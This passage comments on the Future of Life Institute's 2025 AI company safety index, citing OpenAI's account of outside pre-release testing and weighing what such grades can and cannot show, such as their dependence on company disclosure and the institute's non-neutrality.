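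In a published survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies whether they had commissioned outside tests before releasing a model, who ran the tests and which risks they covered. OpenAI answered that the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had helped check its models for key risks, and that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates.

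An index like this can cover things that model tests can't, such as whether a company protects staff who report problems. It also lets customers and journalists compare companies without reading hundreds of pages.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies, and the graders can't inspect what a company keeps private. A company that publishes a lot has an advantage over an equally careful one that publishes little. Rewarding disclosure may be useful, but the amount a company discloses doesn't measure danger. A single overall grade also hides a judgment about how much good paperwork should make up for weak security, and reasonable experts could disagree about that. The institute isn't neutral either, since it organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause. Companies with bad grades will certainly point this out, though it doesn't make the grades wrong.

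Nobody has shown that companies with better safety grades cause less harm. Serious incidents are still rare, and companies find and disclose them at very different rates, so a company that monitors its agents closely may report more incidents than one that doesn't.
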